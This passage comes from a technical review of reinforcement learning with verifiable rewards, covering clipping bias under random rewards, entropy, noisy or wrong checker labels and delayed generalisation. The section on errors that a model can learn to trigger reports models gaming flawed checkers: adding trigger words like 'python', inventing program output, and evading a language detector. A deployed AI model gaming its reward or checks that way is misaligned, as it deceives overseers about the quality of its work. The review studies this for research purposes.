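Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the two effects separately. Policy entropy is the average of −log π over the tokens the model might write next, so it is high when the model spreads its probability widely. For an idealised version of the update with random rewards, the change in entropy H is approximately

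$$\Delta H\approx c\,\big[\,p\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)-q\,(S_{\text{high}}-H)\,\big]$$

Here p is the probability that the next token's ratio is below the floor, and q is the probability that it is above the ceiling. S_low and S_high are the averages of −log π over the tokens below the floor and above the ceiling, respectively, and c is positive. If the tokens outside the limits are rarer than average, both S terms exceed H, so the floor raises entropy and the ceiling lowers it. This need not hold for an arbitrary distribution. Park and colleagues attribute it to language models putting most of their probability on a few tokens. They also report that adjusting the two limits controls entropy in ordinary training with correct rewards.

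### Training with clipping removed

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by removing clipping from random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in three ways. The first was to delete it from the loss function and keep eight updates per batch. The other two were to make only one update per batch, so that clipping never took effect, with batches of either 1,024 or 128 rollouts.

In the main comparison, the run with clipping gained about 21 points and produced more code, while none of the three unclipped runs did the same in 650 steps. The average token probability in the model's rollouts rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Across several seeds, clipped training consistently improved the score, while unclipped training produced no meaningful gain on average.

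The unclipped runs in that average differed widely. When Shao and colleagues deleted clipping from the loss, the results varied enormously from seed to seed, and some runs ended with high scores. The runs with one update per batch stayed within a narrow range, but the team notes that these runs made only an eighth as many updates. A random walk with an eighth as many steps goes about a third as far, so these runs would have varied less whether or not clipping mattered.

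The fairest comparison, between eight clipped and eight unclipped updates per batch, favours clipping on average. But some unclipped seeds do very well and others badly, so an average over a few of them is unreliable. The successful seeds show that a single run can improve a lot without clipping. Shao's team did not establish why, but suggested that noisy updates may sometimes reinforce a useful habit by accident.

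### Algorithms without clipping

Oertell and colleagues compared GRPO with algorithms that follow the true gradient more faithfully. RLOO gives each rollout an advantage equal to its reward minus the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group. This is GRPO's advantage multiplied by a constant, without the division by the standard deviation, and RLOO does not clip. REBEL works on pairs of rollouts, y and y′, and adjusts the model so that

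$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\approx r(y)-r(y')$$

with η setting the size of the change. When the rewards are coin tosses, the best prediction of their difference is zero, and the model satisfies that by staying as it is.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset. With either algorithm, its score rose when the rewards were correct and stayed flat when they were random. By contrast, GRPO and PPO (the older clipped algorithm on which GRPO is based) changed the score considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it on one seed and lowered it on another. If clipping reliably strengthened the habits that help this model, both seeds should have improved, so the result looks more like a random walk.

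The flat curves are also weaker evidence than they seem. According to Chen and colleagues, these experiments used a fifth of the learning rate that Shao's team used. An unclipped run would barely drift at that rate anyway, so the RLOO result does not show that it would stay flat in Shao's set-up.

A much simpler experiment gives better evidence that the bias exists. Oertell and colleagues built a two-armed bandit, a problem with only two possible actions, and gave both the same average reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, did not come to favour either one, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action had been more likely at the start. The experiment involves no language model, so memorised questions, prompts and answer formats cannot have caused the drift.

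A calculation that is not in the blog post suggests why the upper clipping limit has more effect than the lower one. If the rarer action has a probability of 0.1, its limits are 0.12 and 0.08. Random updates move logits, and on that scale the upper limit is 0.20 away and the lower limit 0.25, although both are 0.02 away in probability. Random updates therefore reach the upper limit sooner, so clipping blocks increases in the rare action's probability more often than decreases. The experiment does not show how strong this tendency is in a language model with millions of tokens in each batch.

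### One token in a thousand

Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured how often clipping took effect in repeated training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with fair-coin rewards. They copied Shao's main settings, including the training questions, the learning rate and a clipping limit of 0.2. Clipping affected about 0.1 per cent of tokens on average, and never more than 0.2 per cent.

Their runs also contradicted Shao's. Training without clipping often improved the MATH-500 score, and training with clipping could lower it. They also tried tightening the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.15 or 0.1, with six runs at each setting. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70 per cent, as they had at 0.2. With 8 rollouts per question instead of 16, most runs improved but the results varied more.

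The three sets of experiments used the same model but different settings, as the table shows.

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Random rewards with clipping | Consistent gains | Up on one seed, down on another (GRPO) | Some runs improve, others do not |
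| Random rewards without clipping | No gain on average, with a wide spread if updates per batch stay at eight | Flat (RLOO, REBEL) | Often improves |

Oertell and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off many solutions. The disagreement between the other two teams is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues say they told the model to box its final answer and that Shao's team did not, but the default prompt in Shao's paper includes that instruction. The teams may have used different software, and neither ran enough seeds to rule out luck.

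The 70 per cent figure is close to the 72.2 per cent that the Fudan group got from the untrained model by leaving out the chat template. Perhaps the usual prompt suppresses a better way of answering, and many different random changes can bring it back. That would explain why the successful runs end at similar scores whatever the clipping limit, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Does a ratio of 17 to 1 rule out clipping?

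Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that clipping at the ceiling is too weak to matter. For a rollout of L tokens with advantage A, they compare the unclipped objective, N, with the correction that clipping makes to it, C:

$$N=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\rho_t A,\qquad C=\sum_{t:\,\rho_t>1+\varepsilon}(1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\,A$$

Their training runs used 16 rollouts per question and 4,096 tokens per rollout, with clipping on 0.1 per cent of tokens. With these values, the average size of N is at least 17.15 times that of C, so they conclude that the clipping bias provides no meaningful learning signal.

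The conclusion does not follow, because the random parts of the updates partly cancel over time, while the bias accumulates. The calculation below uses the paper's ratio but is not in the paper. Suppose the unclipped part of each update has size 17 and a random direction, and the clipping bias has size 1 and a fixed direction. After n updates, the random part has moved the model by about 17√n and the bias has moved it by n. These are equal after 17², or about 290, updates, which is fewer than 40 training steps at eight updates per step. After the 2,400 updates in a 300-step run, the random part has moved the model by about 830 and the bias by 2,400.

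This does not prove that clipping matters, either. The ratio is at least 17, but it could be much higher. At 100 to 1, the random part would still be twice as large as the bias after 2,400 updates. The clipping corrections may also partly cancel one another.

Another problem with the ratio is that it measures the value of the objective, whereas training follows the gradient. When ρ is 1.21, clipping changes the token's contribution to the objective by less than 1 per cent but removes its contribution to the gradient. The calculation also treats the optimiser's learning rate as the step size in an idealised update of token probabilities, but the two are different quantities. The measured clipping rate and the unclipped runs that improved are better evidence against Shao's explanation than the bound is.

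### Clipping makes the model more confident

Both teams found that clipping made the model more confident, though they disagree about scores. In Chen and colleagues' runs with random rewards, policy entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Shao's team found that token probabilities rose with clipping but stayed level without it.

The rise comes from the squared effect in the earlier example of two tokens. Chen and colleagues derived the average change in entropy from one unclipped update of size η:

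$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H]\approx-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi\,\eta^2$$

The quantity Φ depends on how unevenly the model spreads its probability. For a choice between two options with probabilities β and 1 − β,

$$\Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Φ is about 0.92 at β = 0.6, so entropy falls on average, and about −0.76 at β = 0.9, so entropy rises. The sign changes at β = 0.824. Random unclipped updates therefore tend to lower a model's confidence when it is already fairly high and raise it when it is low. To see which case applied, the team sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 training questions. Their estimate of Φ was negative for 358 of the questions, which fits the rise in entropy.

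Accuracy improved in some runs while entropy fell and in others while it rose. Greater confidence therefore cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, though it may contribute to those in clipped runs.

### Training for confidence alone

If clipping helps by making the model more confident, training for confidence directly should help too. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. According to Chen and colleagues, Agarwal's team trained models to lower their token-level entropy without checking the answers, and reported substantial gains in reasoning. Other teams got similar results by rewarding low-entropy rollouts or by lowering entropy on a single unlabelled question. One group fitted a formula in which performance R rises as entropy H falls, R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a is positive.

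Making a model more confident helps on questions where its most common answer is right and hurts on the others. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers. If training squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1, the right answer rises to 73 per cent, because it was already the most common answer, though given less than half the time. On another question, the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time, one wrong answer 50 per cent and another 20 per cent. The same change lowers the right answer to 24 per cent. Real training changes the probabilities of tokens rather than of final answers, so this is only an approximation.

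Chen and colleagues found a failure of this kind when they replaced DeepScaleR with harder questions from past AIME exams and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with clipping. After 20 passes through the data, the model's score had fluctuated with little improvement, and in one run it became highly confident while its accuracy got worse. Without clipping, entropy rose, and again some runs improved while others declined. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and a distilled Llama, improved steadily in the early passes through the same questions. Since a confident model isn't necessarily accurate, Chen and colleagues recommend caution with methods that minimise entropy directly.

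### The distilled Llama runs

The Llama model was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues trained it on random rewards without clipping, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps. Around step 150 the gradients became extremely large and the score collapsed. With clipping, the same model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. Clipping evidently did not cause the 11-point rise, but it may have prevented a similar collapse when it was used, as it was designed to do.

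This is one of the clearest gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family. Contamination may explain it, but the paper is inconsistent about this. The main text says that the model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, while an appendix describes the Llama family as uncontaminated. The gain could also have come from shorter answers. Distilled reasoning models write long answers, and the team cut each answer off at 8,192 tokens, so if training made the answers shorter, more of them would have finished within the limit.

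The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains with clipping. Chen and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that a model's strength on the task determines whether random rewards help, and they offer a simple model to explain why.

### Reward misalignment

Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct. A perfect checker gives a mean reward of 0.75, so each correct rollout has a reward 0.25 above the mean, and together they have 12 × 0.25 = 3. This total is the signal in favour of correct answers. With coin tosses, the total for the correct rollouts is zero on average, so the expected loss is 3. In general, with n correct rollouts out of G, the expected loss from random rewards and its variance are

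$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

The expected loss is 4 and its variance is 1 when 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, and they fall to 3 and 0.75 when 12 are correct. Chen and colleagues argue that this loss is smaller for stronger models, which makes their training steadier and improvement more likely. In the paper's experiments, runs that started near 70 per cent accuracy were smoother than those that started near 50 per cent.

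But the formula gives the same result if the numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts are swapped. A weak model with 4 correct rollouts also has an expected loss of 3, and one with a single correct rollout has an expected loss of only 0.94. The expected loss therefore cannot explain why strong models benefit and weak ones do not. A further theorem in the paper does distinguish them, by separating cases where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right answers from cases where the reverse is true. For a model that is mostly right, wrongly rewarded answers cause the smaller part of the loss, and their share shrinks as the model improves.

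In the theory, random rewards always lose, on average, all of the signal that a perfect checker would have provided. With a strong model there is less signal to lose, because most of its rollouts are already correct. This may explain why random rewards do less damage to strong models, but it doesn't explain why their scores would rise. A gain requires something else that moves the model in a useful direction, such as the clipping bias or a random walk that ends in a better way of answering.

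The theory also leaves out differences between models that do not show in their rollouts. In an experiment from autumn 2026, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of one model on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and one checkpoint improved far more than the other.

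## 2025 and 2026: rewards that are right only some of the time

Most real checkers do better than chance but still make errors. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, on MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. In 2025 and 2026, some teams concluded that RLVR tolerates such errors well, and others concluded that it does not. They disagree largely because they studied different kinds of error.

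### The reward gap between right and wrong answers

A checker's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it rewards, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. The difference is Youden's index, J. Because each reward is 1 or 0, J is also the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers:

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{wrong}]$$

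GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so any reward that right and wrong answers receive equally often cancels out. The average push towards correct answers therefore depends on J, the rate at which right answers are rewarded minus the rate at which wrong answers are rewarded. J is 1 for a perfect checker, about 0.90 and 0.50 for the two MATH-500 checkers, and −1 for a fully inverted reward. It is 0 for a coin toss, even a biased one, because the coin rewards right and wrong answers equally often.

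If each verdict is flipped at random with probability e, then J = 1 − 2e, which is the same scale used to place noisy rewards between ground-truth and random ones. J is therefore 0.8 when 10 per cent of verdicts are flipped, 0.2 when 40 per cent are, and 0 when 50 per cent are.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and noise changes that too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that in large groups the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

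$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)},\qquad q=\mathrm{FPR}+Js$$

where s is the share of correct answers and q the share of rewarded ones. If the model gets half its answers right, symmetric flips leave σ at 0.5, and the gap shrinks in proportion to J. On a question that it solves one time in ten, a perfect checker gives σ = 0.3 and a gap of 3.3. Flipping 10 per cent of verdicts raises σ to 0.38 and lowers the gap to 2.1, a loss of 38 per cent instead of 20. The noise hands out extra rewards in groups that would otherwise contain few, and the division then shrinks the useful part of the signal. The additional loss is smaller in groups of 8 or 16.

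### Slower learning or reversed learning

Rad and colleagues presented their theory at ICML 2026. In its simplest version the model chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. If w is the probability of the wrong one and η the learning rate, then on average

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Everything on the right of the equation except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction. Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. When J is zero, the model drifts in no particular direction. Noise that leaves J positive therefore changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". The equation also implies that a model that never produces the right answer cannot learn it, because nothing changes at w = 1.

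The derivation assumes that errors are random and that updates are small enough for clipping not to matter. It predicts no systematic change at J = 0, so it cannot explain why coin-toss rewards raised Qwen's scores.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. Late in training, the slowdown can be much greater. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as long. If the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, the error is inversely proportional to time itself, and the same improvement takes ten times as long. With a KL penalty, the model settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the reference model. A lower J puts that balance at a lower accuracy, and more training does not raise it.

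To test the theory, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems without a KL penalty, with five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted (%) | Correct programs rejected (%) | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
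| 0.0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.16 |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The claim about end points is less well supported, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. The score also collapsed much faster at J = −0.1 than the theory suggests, since J = 0.3 is three times as far from zero but moved the score by only 2 to 3 points. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which exceeded the length limit and received no reward, pushing J down further.

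At J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The formula for σ may explain this. When most programs are wrong, a checker that accepts 70 per cent of them makes the rewards vary much more, and dividing by σ weakens the signal. The team instead cites its result on late training, but that result supports the opposite conclusion, because rejecting correct answers is what slows learning there.

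### Learning with 40 per cent of rewards flipped

The best-known claim of robustness to noisy rewards predates the theory. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO with four rollouts per question. They flipped the rewards of all four rollouts for a randomly chosen share of questions. With 40 per cent of questions flipped, the model's MATH-500 score rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent without noise. Training failed when 50 per cent were flipped, where J is zero.

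The starting score is misleading, and it makes a loss of under 4 points look small beside a gain of 67. The Fudan group got 67.6 per cent from the same untrained model without a chat template. Measured from 67.6, the clean run gained about 8 points and the noisy run about 4, so the noise may have removed half of the real improvement. This comparison is rough because the test conditions differed.

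Another of Lv's experiments weakens the claim further. The team ignored correctness and rewarded 40 phrases such as "First I need to", with a penalty for repetition. The score peaked at 70.21 per cent, less than 2 points below the noisy run's peak, before the answers grew too long to finish. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason in pre-training and that reinforcement learning brought this out. Their Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it collapsed with rewards flipped on 30 per cent of questions, where J is still 0.4.

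Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips of single rollouts to do little more than slow training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the opposite for code. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and scored it by the unit tests its programs passed. The clean runs finished at 0.884. Flipping 10 per cent of whole groups gave 0.883, while flipping 10 per cent of single rollouts gave 0.863, though with only two seeds.

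The two could differ because of how GRPO computes advantages. Flipping every reward in a group exactly reverses the advantages, so if this happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − 2e) times the clean one. A group whose rollouts are all wrong has equal rewards before and after the flip, so it produces no update. Flipping verdicts individually can make such a group produce one. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the trainer flips each verdict with probability 0.1, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one flips. When exactly one does, that wrong rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and the model moves towards it. These updates have no consistent direction, but they add randomness to training.

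When up to 20 per cent of groups had all their rewards flipped, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the result without noise. The 95 per cent interval at 20 per cent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss remains possible. At 40 per cent, the best single-answer accuracy fell from 81.4 to 75.6 per cent. Plesner and colleagues did not add noise to the penalty for badly formatted answers, so part of the reward stayed reliable even in their noisiest runs.

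### Labels that are wrong every time

In these experiments, rewards are flipped at random, regardless of what the model wrote. Zhu and Kang (2026) object in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that real checkers are usually deterministic, so a wrong stored answer causes the same error each time the question comes up.

Zhu and Kang also sampled 20 of the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as incorrect, and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers but only one recorded, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. To remove the correct labels, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, compared these answers with the labels using a symbolic checker, and gave the remaining cases to a GPT-5 judge. They inspected 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and found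 no errors. The process removed 16.4 per cent of the data, leaving a set of 12,769 questions with wrong labels.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct ones, and the gaps on AIME and AMC were similar. It did no better than when it was rewarded for format alone. Averaged over the tests, the gap grew from 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong to 9.8 when all of them were. Pass@k fell below the untrained model's for every k above 1, by up to 6.1 points.

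In Shao's experiments, training on incorrect labels had given a score only 5.0 points lower than training on correct ones. Some of the difference between the two papers' results may come from the cleaning, but Zhu and Kang also used ten times the learning rate. The flaw does not affect the result with coin-toss rewards, which use no labels. Training on the cleaned labels still left single-answer accuracy slightly above the untrained model's, so "destructive" here means that most of the benefit of training on correct labels was lost. This slight gain does not fit the theory based on J. When the stored answer is wrong, no correct answer earns a reward, so J cannot be positive, and accuracy should fall or stay the same. But a model that is also learning to format its answers can still improve.

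Random labels did far more damage. Zhu and Kang replaced each reference answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and scores fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A random label rewards only answers that match it, and these are almost always wrong, whereas a coin toss rewards answers regardless of whether they are right.

Wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes are harmful for a related reason, because training on them strengthened the model's existing errors. The model already tended to give those answers, so it earned rewards 149 per cent higher on average than with correct labels, and its policy entropy was 9 per cent lower. When a trainer instead flips the rewards for a whole question, every wrong answer gets a reward, so no particular one is favoured.

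The team also tested the effect of human errors in the training data. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 questions sampled from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Training on the original sample instead of the corrected one lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. This is one of the few results on noisy rewards for models above 32 billion parameters.

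### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A checker can also make mistakes that depend on how an answer is written. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such mistakes to a perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which began with about 20 per cent of answers correct and reached about 90 per cent when trained with the original, perfect checker.

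| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually with a similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common typesetting command | Slower learning |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy rises, then stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy rises, then stalls |
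| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Rejecting correct answers did limited harm, because the model could find another way to write them. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector fail.

Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. A model that gets 20 per cent of its sums right earns an average reward of 0.2 by working them out, but an answer containing "python" earns 1 every time. If only a few of the untrained model's wrong answers contain the word, the checker's FPR is low and J is close to 1. As the model uses the word more often, FPR approaches 1 and J approaches 0. J therefore depends on both the checker and the model's current answers, so a value measured before training can be badly out of date by step 50.

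*Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 85.6 per cent with the perfect checker, 64.3 with "Certainly" and 0.6 with "python". The two words led to such different accuracies because the model usually still did the sum properly after "Certainly", but with "python" it wrote a program that it could not run and invented the output. For the sum above, the "python" model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The same habit of predicting a program's output had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

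Egashira and colleagues measure this link with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Here S_t is the set of answers containing the trigger, and A* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. C(t) is negative if answers with the trigger are worse than average. The team repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases led to collapse if C(t) was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative C(t) tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

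A checker with a lower error rate can produce worse training results. When the team accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start than when it accepted both, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, because the reward pushed every estimate in one direction. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step largely eliminated the plateaus. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and the model usually kept using the trigger.

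Plesner and colleagues saw something similar without planting an error. They replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. When the judge had 4 billion parameters, its rewards kept rising while the real score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the real score reached 0.871. They ran only one seed for each judge and did not establish what the model had learned to exploit.

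### Incomplete test suites

Some repeated mistakes in a reward are not easy to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied mistakes of this kind in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems that many developers already use for training. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred tests per problem. Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests and another with the extra ones, using the same problems and five seeds, and preregistered the main comparisons.

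The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct scored only 0.20 points lower on unseen problems after training with them. The upper confidence limit for this loss was 0.75 points, and Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Two other model families also stayed within that margin.

The share of wrong programs that earned rewards was at its long-run level from the first steps. Untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to make more of them. A bug that passes the tests for one problem usually won't pass the tests for the next, whereas the word "python" works on every sum. On closer inspection, about half of the accepted programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults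 in the tests.

Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, later extended to 800. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find weaknesses that these did not. Sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them predicted fairly accurately which problems would reward wrong code.

### Correcting for a noisy checker

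A model's reward can rise while its accuracy falls. Suppose a checker accepts 50 per cent of a model's answers at first and 80 per cent later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 10 to 50 per cent. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct then falls from 45 to 40 per cent. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that one cannot, in general, detect this from training records alone. The records would look the same if every accepted answer had been correct, because the checker would have given the same rewards. Finding the errors requires outside information, such as a person's check of a sample of accepted answers.

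Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use estimated error rates to correct the training signal. Their "backward" correction replaces the reward with one that is right on average. For a reward of 1 or 0, this means

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

The reward r averages TPR for correct answers and FPR for wrong ones, so the corrected reward r̂ averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With 10 per cent symmetric flips, a reward of 1 becomes 1.125 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.125. With 40 per cent, they become 3 and −2. The correction restores the average but magnifies the noise, and at J = 0 it would divide by zero.

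The correction has to come after GRPO computes its advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel any earlier rescaling of the rewards. Cai's team also developed a "forward" correction, which reweights the updates and needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. To estimate that rate during training, they use a small language model to recheck about 10 per cent of rejected answers. In one test with a checker that rejected certain formats, *Checking the Checkers* reports a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

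Both corrections assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Wrong labels break this assumption because they are concentrated on particular questions, and an average error rate does not show which ones. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates and found no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO. On the database questions, models trained with the forward correction on the original labels scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected labels. As of September 2026, nobody had tested either correction against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

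## 2025 and 2026: reports of delayed generalisation in large language models

In grokking, a network fits its training examples but does well on unseen ones only much later. This differs from the slower learning that errors in a checker usually cause. In 2025 and 2026, several teams reported late improvements in language models, some during reinforcement learning and others during pre-training, and compared them with grokking. Each comparison depends on what the team counted as fitting the training examples.

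### Improvement after the only training question is solved

The point at which a model has fitted its training data is easiest to identify when there is only one example. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, a team from the University of Washington and Microsoft trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single question about the pressure of wind on a sail. Solving it requires setting up a formula and then finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. Before this training, the model usually got as far as the cube root, and it answered 12.7 in 57.8 per cent of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3 per cent.

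Each training step used 128 copies of the question with eight rollouts each. Accuracy on the question approached 100 per cent before step 100, yet the model's average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When the model was trained on a geometry question instead, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The team calls this continued improvement post-saturation generalisation.

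After about 1,400 steps, the model began to answer the sail question with long stretches of gibberish in several languages, mixed with the correct calculation, but it still answered test questions normally. The table shows its MATH-500 score and the share of its answers with a boxed result during training.

| Step | MATH-500 score (%) | Answers with a boxed result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 59.6 |
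| 20 | 53.8 | 83.6 |
| 60 | 69.8 | 97.4 |
| 500 | 70.4 | 96.6 |
| 1,300 | 72.2 | 96.6 |
| 1,860 | 74.0 | 94.2 |

This curve does not show grokking, because almost nine-tenths of the gain came in the first 60 steps, with no long period of poor test performance after the model had fitted its example. Much of the early gain probably came from formatting, but the last 4 points did not, because the share of boxed answers had stopped rising by then.

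The geometry run comes closer to the definition. Its final average of about 36 per cent implies roughly 26 per cent at step 500, compared with 17.6 per cent for the untrained model. About half of the gain therefore came after step 500, but the score had already risen substantially by then.

The effect also seems fragile. When the team trained the same model on 1,209 questions, test scores began to fall before training accuracy levelled off. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started to deteriorate within 200 steps in almost every set-up. A distilled Qwen model deteriorated after about 100 steps of training on one question.

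### Does weight decay separate this from grokking?

The one-example team also concluded that their result was not grokking, but for a different reason. They trained the model with different parts of the training objective removed. With only the reward term, it reached 71.8 per cent on MATH-500. Adding weight decay gave 71.4 per cent, and then adding a KL penalty gave 70.8 per cent. With weight decay and the KL penalty but no reward term, the model reached only 39.0 per cent. The team reasoned that grokking depends heavily on weight decay, whereas this improvement did not.

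That argument rules out only grokking driven by weight decay. Power's division network, Kumar's network and Prieto's networks all grokked without it. The early rise in test scores is a better reason to distinguish the two.

The team reported the best score from each run, so small differences between these runs mean little. One run had every term switched off and could not have changed the model, but it still reached 39.8 per cent, compared with the usual starting score of 36.0.

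Training continued to have an effect after the model had solved its only question because the model still made occasional mistakes. These resulted from an entropy bonus in the full objective, a term that rewards varied output. When all eight rollouts in a group are right, every advantage is zero, but a group that contains an error still produces an update. If the model is right 99.5 per cent of the time, about 5 of the 128 groups in each step contain an error. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150.

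The team suggests that the bonus makes the model try new ways of answering, while training on the question penalises those that lead to a wrong answer. Further results fit this idea. When the team reduced the question to the cube root, which leaves less to vary, the model reached 65.4 per cent, about the same as with a reward for format alone. When they replaced the stored answer with 4, a wrong answer the model could learn to give, it reached only 57.0 per cent. With a wrong answer too large for the model to guess, it reached 64.4 per cent.

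Even with no reward, the entropy bonus raised the model's score from 36.0 to 63.4 per cent in about 20 steps, before the output became random and the score fell to zero. Agarwal's team had reported gains from lowering entropy. If raising and lowering entropy both help, at least for a while, neither is likely to be teaching the model mathematics. The one-example team suspects that the entropy bonus mainly corrects formatting.

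*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics question also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. One question cannot teach a model those subjects, so the training must have improved the model's use of what it had already learned.

### A flat reward followed by a jump

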